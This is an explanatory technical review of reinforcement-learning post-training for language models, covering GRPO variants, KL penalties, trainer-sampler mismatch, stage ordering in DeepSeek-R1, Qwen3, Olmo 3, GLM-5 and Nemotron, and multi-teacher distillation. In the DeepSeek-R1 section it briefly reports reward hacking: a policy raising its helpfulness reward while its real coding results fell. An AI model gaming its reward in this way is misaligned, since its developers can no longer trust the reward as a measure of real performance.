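*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from a failed replication. Plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. One fault was that the policy's answers soon became nearly identical. With ε = 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it, whereas a token at 90% has a limit of 108% and is in effect free. The team raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. It also averaged the loss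 over all tokens in the group instead of over answers, so that long, rambling answers no longer had a diluted penalty. Finally, it kept sampling until every prompt in the batch had both correct and wrong answers. The team added its changes one at a time:

| Change added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
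| Gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| Average over tokens | 42 |
| Drop prompts with uniform results | 50 |

The last change brought the largest gain, as the arithmetic for all-correct groups would suggest. But the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added. AIME also has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little. DAPO passed DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps.

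Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") corrects the two divisions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by |yᵢ| spreads an answer's advantage over its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000, which favors longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, and it also drops the standard deviation. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The length division may also explain some of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training, which is popularly read as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. The researchers found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dropping the standard deviation also shrinks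 the advantages, by a factor of nearly 3 when one answer in a group of 8 is correct.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes the ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a weight based on a single sampled token corrects nothing and mostly adds noise, which builds up over long answers until training collapses. They use one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

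s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

The average varies far less than single-token ratios do, so the clipping limits are very close to 1, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If a 1,000-token answer has become 65% more likely, its total log-ratio is 0.5 and s is about 1.0005. That is above the upper limit, so if the advantage is positive, the entire answer contributes nothing to the gradient. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster with the same compute.

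The gain matters most for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router in each layer sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for a given answer changed after each update, which made token ratios fluctuate widely. In Xiaomi's experiments on the same model family, GRPO collapsed at step 120 after reaching a best average of 48.8 on four mathematics tests, while GSPO reached 66.8 without collapsing. The reason for GSPO's stability is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing GSPO's weights while keeping its clipping left the learning curves almost unchanged, so the benefit may come from discarding whole answers whose probability has changed too much.

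MiniMax had the opposite complaint, that clipping discards the wrong tokens. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a turn in the reasoning, but its base model rarely produced them. When a good rollout contained one, the first update raised its ratio past the limit, and it then dropped out of the other updates on that batch, of which MiniMax ran 16. DAPO's higher limit helped too little. CISPO, the algorithm in *MiniMax-M1*, caps the weight and keeps the token:

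contribution = min(w, 1 + ε) · A · ∇ log π(token)

With a cap of 1.28, a token with w = 1.5 and a positive advantage would contribute nothing to the gradient under PPO's rule, but would have a weight of 1.28 under CISPO. The cap slightly biases the gradient. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half the steps. Most of these comparisons come from the teams that proposed the methods, and the settings differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

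### Dropping the KL penalty

*DeepSeekMath* kept the penalty but moved it from the reward into the loss, so that it would not complicate the calculation of the advantages. For each token, with ρ for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, the penalty is

β · (ρ − log ρ − 1)

The bracketed term is 0 when both models give the token the same probability. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, ρ is 0.5 and the term is 0.19, which DeepSeek multiplied by a β of 0.04.

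DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO all omit the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the main argument for omitting it. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares answers does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model. *DAPO* adds that the policy has to move far from the starting model anyway to learn to reason at length. Omitting the penalty also removes the need for a reference model. If a program also replaces the reward model and there is no value model, the policy is the only one of PPO's four large networks that remains.

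Other recipes keep a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes it in GRPO, and Tülu 3 used it even with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3's overall average fell when the penalty was weaker, which is the best practical reason for keeping one. The verifiable reward measures only the skill being trained, and the penalty protects the model's other skills.

In theory, training can also damage the skill it is meant to improve. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE drives that probability almost to zero. The average reward still rises because other fairly good answers become more likely. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time. A penalty tied to the starting model does not prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to permit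 the final improvement is also too weak to stop the early loss. Periodically tying the penalty to the latest policy instead does help, and both *DeepSeekMath*, between rounds, and ProRL, a later recipe for long training runs, did this. The proof shows that collapse is possible but does not show that it is common. The proof also requires rewards with more than two levels, because with one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer.

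Variety among correct answers can still shrink with a pass-or-fail reward. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that under certain conditions random noise in repeated updates lowers variety on average, even when every answer earns the same reward. They propose a penalty that applies only to how probability is shared among correct answers, leaving the policy free to become correct more often. The disagreement over KL is therefore partly about what the penalty should preserve. The case for dropping the ordinary KL penalty is strong for a narrow mathematics run scored by a program, but weaker for a general assistant or when a trained model supplies the reward.

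### When two programs disagree about the same model

Calculating the ratio w requires knowing how likely the policy was to write each token. Usually one program, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts, and another, such as Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the two therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, and even fresh rollouts come from a slightly different model than the one in training. The average gap is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near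 0.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse, because a rounding error can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran about 20 million tokens from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through both programs. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records the experts chosen during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. Replay cut the KL divergence between the two programs from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a model without experts, and slowed training by only 3.45%.

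MiniMax traced its own mismatch to the output layer, where large values lost accuracy in a low-precision number format. The reward did not rise until MiniMax switched that layer to 32-bit numbers, which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99. NVIDIA combined both remedies in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* and reports that together they cut the KL error between the programs more than tenfold, but does not say how much each contributed.

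Any remaining difference between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities needs correcting in the formula. One method multiplies each token's gradient by a weight, which is the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's, up to a cap. If the sampler gave a token 10% and the trainer gives it 15%, the weight is 1.5. If the trainer gives it 40%, the weight would be 4, but a cap of 2 reduces it to 2. Masking is stricter and discards such cases. *QaRL* (2026) describes a version that rejects samples whose weights are too large, and *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes one that accepts or rejects each response as a whole. In a later distillation stage, NVIDIA masked individual tokens whose weights were below 0.2 or above 5.

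Stale rollouts are a separate source of mismatch. Long answers can take far longer to generate than short ones, so many systems let generation continue while the trainer updates the weights, and some rollouts then come from an older policy. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the two sources by also computing the trainer's probability under the old weights. If that is 11% in the example above, the weight of 1.5 splits into a factor of 1.1 from the software and a factor of 1.36 from later updates.

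They then trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles with each kind of mismatch. In one set-up the sampler used low-precision numbers, and in the other it kept its initial weights for the whole run of 40 steps. Besides capped weights, they tested score centering, which subtracts from each token's gradient the average gradient under the sampler's probabilities. That average is zero when the two programs agree. Accuracy started at 8.2%:

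| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Centering fully corrected for the rounding errors, but nothing fully corrected for staleness. Li and colleagues explain that rounding errors stay roughly constant, whereas the error from a stale rollout distorts the next update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler. They recommend reloading the sampler's weights once a few rollouts dominate the weighted average. The experiments used a tiny model and short runs, but larger systems also limit staleness. NVIDIA allowed rollouts to be at most one update old when training its agent specialist and at most two when training its reasoning specialist.

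The most cautious approach is to use each batch for a single update. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to run code while they reasoned. Training collapsed with four updates per batch but stayed stable with one, and adding routing replay raised the final score further.

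## In what order do the training stages come?

Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Most developers of open-weight models now use a similar sequence. They disagree about how much fine-tuning should come before reinforcement learning and whether to train mathematics, programming and chat together or one after another.

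### DeepSeek-R1

For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first tried skipping supervised fine-tuning. It produced R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and keeping to this format. DeepSeek used no trained reward model here because it had found that policies exploit such models in large runs.

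The run lasted 10,400 steps. At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

Two details in DeepSeek's own account weaken its claim that the model worked out for itself how to reason. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. The word "wait" became common at around the same time, so some of the apparent discovery may just be an effect of the higher limit. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI models, so reinforcement learning may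 have strengthened habits that were already there.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero to make the data for the first stage.

That first stage was a "cold start", a short round of fine-tuning that gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. R1-Zero answered thousands of reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept the readable answers with correct results. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the model's output. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to make the product pleasant to use.

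Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems came next, with R1-Zero's rewards plus one for language consistency. The consistency reward equaled the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency steadily worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but made coding scores slightly worse.

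In the third stage, DeepSeek had the new model write several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. This is rejection sampling, as in Llama 2, but it filters by correctness instead of a reward model's score. Where a program could not check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, many of which were reused from DeepSeek-V3's training, to roughly 600,000 of the reasoning samples, then fine-tuned on all 804,745 samples.

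The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of prompts. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, and the language reward stayed. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained two reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, not people, had judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. This model scored the final answer and ignored the reasoning.
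- The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. It read the reasoning as well.

DeepSeek limited the general prompts and these two models to the final 400 steps, less than a quarter of the stage, because it had found that longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern in 2022.

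DeepSeek tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After reasoning RL | After 804,745 samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
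| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start put the model 19 points below R1-Zero in mathematics but doubled the chat score. Reasoning RL recovered most of the loss in mathematics, and the last stage produced the largest gain in chat. Some of that chat gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the helpfulness pairs with the prompt format of Arena-Hard, another chat test. The last stage added 17 points on Arena-Hard.

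R1-Zero still beats the finished R1 on GPQA, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad by 88.1 to 78.8. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores, but R1-Zero also had a much longer run of reinforcement learning and a higher length limit, so this comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

Leaving out the base model, the whole project took 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. R1-Zero accounted for about two-thirds of that.

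### Qwen3, Olmo 3 and GLM-5

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence of stages for its largest models, with the added aim of giving a single model two modes, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers immediately.

Qwen3 also begins with a cold start. Alibaba removed prompts that were hard to verify and those that an older Qwen model could already answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, generated the example answers. Alibaba then used reinforcement learning to train reasoning on only 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier, whereas DeepSeek had about 80,000 reasoning prompts. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 still improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024 in 170 steps.

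A round of fine-tuning then added the fast mode. To protect the reasoning that the model had just learned, Alibaba took the reasoning examples for this round from the model's own correct answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three kinds of reward:

- rules, for instructions and formats that a program can check;
- a score from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the answer with a reference;
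- a score from a reward model trained on human preferences, for prompts without a reference.

The finished model scored 85.7 on AIME 2024, so the two general stages did no visible damage on that benchmark. Combining the modes may still have hurt performance. Wang, Lee and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) that Alibaba later went back to separate models, and that the dedicated reasoning versions did much better than the combined ones had in reasoning mode.

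The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) kept the two kinds of model separate from the start. Its November 2025 blog post, *Olmo 3*, announces a model family with public data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Think branch follows Tülu 3's order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints and describes the last stage as a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards, no KL penalty and about 105,000 prompts.

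The Instruct branch, which answers without long reasoning, starts from the Think model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million more examples with the reasoning removed, ran DPO on about 260,000 pairs, and finished with the same reinforcement learning stage. A third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture, so researchers can study one kind of reward at a time.

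Ai2 also found that it had stopped reinforcement learning too early. After the first release, it trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours), going over the same dataset again. Scores rose by at least 5 points on AIME, at least 4 on IFEval, and more than 20 on IFBench, a newer test of following instructions.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the longest sequence of training stages of the three. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, in roughly equal parts. Each kind of problem has its own judge or testing system, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics and science, Z.ai chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could. The next stage trains agents on more than 10,000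 software tasks, as well as terminal work and web searches, all with results that can be checked.

General reinforcement learning comes next. It aims first at removing errors, then at a natural and considerate tone, and at quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. Z.ai scores answers with a combination of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. It finds generative reward models harder to exploit, but their scores are noisier than those of outcome reward models. Z.ai also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-generated text tends to make the writing wordy and formulaic.

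Each of these stages can make the model lose some of what it learned in earlier ones. Z.ai therefore ends with distillation, using checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers.

NVIDIA has published two more chains. Wang and colleagues trained the Nemotron-Cascade models in one domain after another, while *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that trained on 21 environments at once.

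| Model | Starting point | Stages, with rewards in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base | SFT; DPO; RL (programs) |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL (correct answer, format) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Cold-start SFT; reasoning RL (rules, language); SFT on 804,745 samples; mixed RL (rules, language, reward models for the last 400 steps) |
| Qwen3, largest models | Qwen3 base | Cold-start SFT; reasoning RL (verifiers); SFT for two modes; general RL (rules, judge with reference, preference model) |
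| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 base | SFT; DPO; RL (verifiable rewards) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think after SFT | SFT; DPO; RL (as for Think) |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 base | RL (one domain or a general mixture) |
| GLM-5 | GLM-5 base | SFT; reasoning RL (pass or fail); agent RL (checkable results); general RL (rules, outcome and generative reward models); distillation |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Qwen3 base, 8B and 14B | SFT; RLHF (single-score reward model); RL on instructions (constraint checks), mathematics (answer checks), code (tests) and software repair, in turn |
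| Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Super base | SFT; RL in 21 environments (verifiers, GenRM); software RL (tests); RLHF (GenRM) |

### Base model or fine-tuned model?

DeepSeek argues for starting from the base model because example answers can limit what the policy explores. People who write out solutions tend to leave out the checking and backtracking, so a model that imitates them may never learn to do either. R1-Zero shows that a large base model can reach a high level in mathematics without such examples.

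*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tests how far this holds for a small model. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained three versions of each checkpoint: one with reinforcement learning alone, one with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and one with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

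On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, it beat fine-tuning alone and matched the two steps combined. On the harder MATH problems, it improved every checkpoint but never matched either of the versions trained on worked solutions.

The 18% is also the best of four random seeds. At that stage some seeds hardly improved, although their training rewards looked almost identical to those of the successful seeds. The policy learned more from each question with 64 sampled answers than with 5, but both settings usually ended at a similar accuracy, and the larger groups used more compute early on.

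One result favours skipping fine-tuning. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, the model became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but slightly less likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. When reinforcement learning started from the pretrained checkpoint, both rates improved. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving few new ones to find through reinforcement learning. Pipelines that use different prompts in the two stages, as Qwen3 and Nemotron-Cascade do, may be less affected.

 

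Reinforcement learning can start from a base model that already solves some of the problems, but a model that almost never solves them needs demonstrations first. Developers also have to consider readability and chat, which a reward for correct answers doesn't measure. Every general-purpose model in the table above went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Ai2 offers its RL-Zero models mainly as research baselines.

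Developers differ on how much fine-tuning to do before reinforcement learning. Alibaba advises keeping the cold start small, in both examples and training steps, so that it teaches the pattern of reasoning without restricting what reinforcement learning can add. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was first trained on tens of millions of cold-start examples, about half of them mathematics. A small model probably gains more from imitation because it finds fewer good solutions by itself.

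A heavily fine-tuned model can still improve with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 14-billion-parameter model on answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1 with 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, from 63.1 to 74.6, above DeepSeek-R1-0528's 73.3. The gain was smaller on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, where reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points to the 81.1 the model had already reached through fine-tuning.

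Other developers improve the starting point for reinforcement learning in steps. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai trained an agent with reinforcement learning until progress slowed. It then replaced the original cold-start examples with the trained model's answers, fine-tuned a new model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) puts distillation from a stronger teacher between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that including a step of this kind consistently gave better results after reinforcement learning than skipping it.

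### All domains together or one at a time?

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in one stage on mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, long documents, puzzles and several kinds of agent task. The stage used 21 environments, which drew on 37 datasets, and each update used 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. NVIDIA reports that this mixture gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment severely worsened results on other benchmarks. It attributes the stability to every update reflecting the whole range of tasks, which limits how much any single task can change the model. Z.ai likewise reports steady gains in all four domains of GLM-5's mixed reasoning stage.

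Wang and colleagues prefer to train one domain at a time, partly for practical reasons. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but checking code means running it, and a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check. The domains also need different settings. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage allowed responses of up to 12,000 tokens, while its mathematics stage for the 8-billion-parameter models started with a limit of 24,000 and ended with one of 40,000.

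The obvious danger is that each new domain erases the last. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to this than supervised fine-tuning, because the policy writes its own training data. Old habits keep turning up in its answers, and they survive if they still earn reward. The team also kept the prompts of different stages apart and moved from general skills to specialized ones. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that has both a reasoning and a fast mode:

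| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instructions | After mathematics | After code and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 37.2 |

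Most losses are small. The exception is RLHF, which cut the IFEval score by more than 20 points because the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The next stage more than reversed this drop, but in early experiments it lowered chat quality because the constraint checks measured only whether an answer met the constraints.

For the model with two modes, Wang and colleagues solved the problem by training instruction following only in the fast mode. For models that always reason, they combined the two signals. With z for the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average, the reward was

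R = 1 + σ(z) if the answer meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise

An answer that meets the constraints receives a reward of 1.73 if the reward model scores it one standard deviation above average, and 1.27 if it scores one standard deviation below. An answer that breaks a constraint receives zero, however well written it is. The reward model's score therefore only ranks answers that meet the constraints, unlike in Tülu 3's noisier mixture of the two signals.

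Wang and colleagues initially trained their model on mathematics and code before RLHF, but found that starting with RLHF worked better. RLHF made the model less repetitive and wordy, so more of its reasoning fitted within the length limit. The code score rose by 10.5 points during the RLHF stage, even though that stage contained no programming problems. Swapping the order of RLHF and instruction following gave much worse results.

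Nemotron-Cascade ran RLHF first, although the usual practice is to leave preference rewards until late. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later extended to cover R1) argues that R1 could use such rewards only once its reasoning was solid. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage lasted about 800 steps, twice as long as R1 trained with its reward models. But its reward model had 72 billion parameters, while its policies had only 8 or 14 billion. DeepSeek had no such advantage in size, since its helpfulness reward model shared R1's architecture. Nemotron-Cascade's reward model also scored only responses to the kinds of prompts it had trained on, and the team removed mathematics from this stage after finding that including it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

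NVIDIA's two findings can be reconciled. The regressions Nemotron 3 Super showed after training on a single environment resemble the drop in Nemotron-Cascade's IFEval score after RLHF. A cascade can still work if a later stage reverses such regressions, which is manageable with five domains but would be much harder with 21. Nemotron 3 Super also had some separate stages. Software engineering had its own because its rollouts are slow and long, and a round of RLHF came at the end, although the generative reward model had also supplied rewards during the joint stage.

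These results don't include one model trained both ways on the same data, which is what we would need to decide between the two approaches. For now, it seems sensible to mix tasks that take a similar time to run and check, and to give slow tasks their own stage. A model can still lose skills over a long chain of stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher in GLM-5's last stage as a memory of earlier training, and notes that Nemotron-Cascade 2 has since also added distillation to its cascade.

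## Why do some pipelines train specialists and distil them into one model?

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 environments at once, but such a mixture was harder to balance for its next model, Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that each added environment leaves fewer samples per batch for the others, which weakens the learning signal in each domain. Ultra's mixed stage covered about 15 areas, from terminal use to chat, and each update used 512 prompts, so an even split would give each area about 34. Domains can also interfere with each other, and training on them one after another risks erasing earlier skills.

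Another approach is to train a separate copy of the model, called a specialist, for each domain and then combine them. Each specialist gets its own reward and settings. Ultra's software specialist, for example, took up to 200 turns per task and learned from hidden tests, while its chat specialist learned from a generative reward model. Teams can train specialists in parallel, and if one run fails, the others are unaffected. The main difficulty is getting all their skills into one model.

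### From generated data to graded tokens

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek trained the final model on data that its specialists had generated, then ran a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. When training on specialist data, a model learns only from situations that the specialists got into. If, in its own answer, it later makes an early mistake that no specialist would have made, it has no example of how to continue.

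In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes the answer itself, and a stronger model (the teacher) rates every token of it. Xiaomi used multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), with a group of specialists as the teachers, to train its 309-billion-parameter open-weight model (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* then kept V3.2's way of training specialists but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties.

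NVIDIA adopted the method for Ultra, and smaller developers followed. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four.

### How MOPD works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, a study by Xiaomi and Peking University, set out the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad mixture of examples. Copies of this model become specialists through reinforcement learning, and another copy becomes the student. Each distillation step then goes as follows:

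1. The student writes an answer to a prompt from one of the domains.
2. The specialist for that domain, whose weights are frozen, reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own and updates the student.

The student minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, added up over the positions t in its own answer:

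loss = Σₜ Σᵥ π(v) · log( π(v) / π_T(v) )

Here v runs over every possible next token, π(v) is the student's probability for it and π_T(v) is the teacher's, both given the text so far. The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights by the student's probabilities, so it mostly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. The forward version weights by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for missing things the teacher might write.

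Computing the inner sum takes probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The token that the student actually wrote provides an estimate, and with it the loss turns into the policy gradient used in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that every token has its own advantage:

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.60 and the student assigns it 0.20, the advantage is log(0.60/0.20) = +1.10, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.05 and the student 0.50, the advantage is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30, and the update makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero.

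Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, while the teacher gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The advantages are +1.10 and −0.69. Weighted by how often the student picks each token, they average −0.33, which is the negative of the KL divergence. The student can raise this average to zero only by matching the teacher.

GRPO gives every token in a 10,000-token answer the same advantage, whereas MOPD calculates a separate one for each token. MOPD also doesn't need a group of answers to compare. NVIDIA used one rollout for each of 1,024 prompts per batch and found no benefit from more. The teacher only processes existing answers, which is much faster than generating them, and Ma and colleagues report that this added almost nothing to the running time. Each answer goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the total number of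 answers to process.

However, a token's teacher advantage doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Xiaomi therefore adds an outcome advantage by default, multiplied by a weight α. If a token has a teacher advantage of −0.30 in a correct answer whose GRPO advantage is +1.73, and α is 0.2, the total is −0.30 + 0.2 × 1.73 = +0.05. The token becomes slightly more likely, although the teacher advantage alone would have made it less likely. The student can therefore learn to outperform its teachers. Motif 3's training pipeline turns off outcome rewards during distillation, so the teachers are the only source of feedback.

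### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with its alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same starting checkpoint and three domains. The last column gives the share of the gap between the starting model and the specialists that each method closed, averaged over the domains:

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software repair | Gap closed |
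|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| RL on all domains together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| RL on one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaging specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Adding up specialists' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
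| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD scores highest overall, but it beats joint training by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software repair. Only three domains compete in the joint run, so this is a mild test of the problem that led NVIDIA to adopt MOPD. Its advantage in speed is larger, since it reached the specialists' level with about 25,000 samples for instructions and 30,000 for software, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to get close. But the specialists first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

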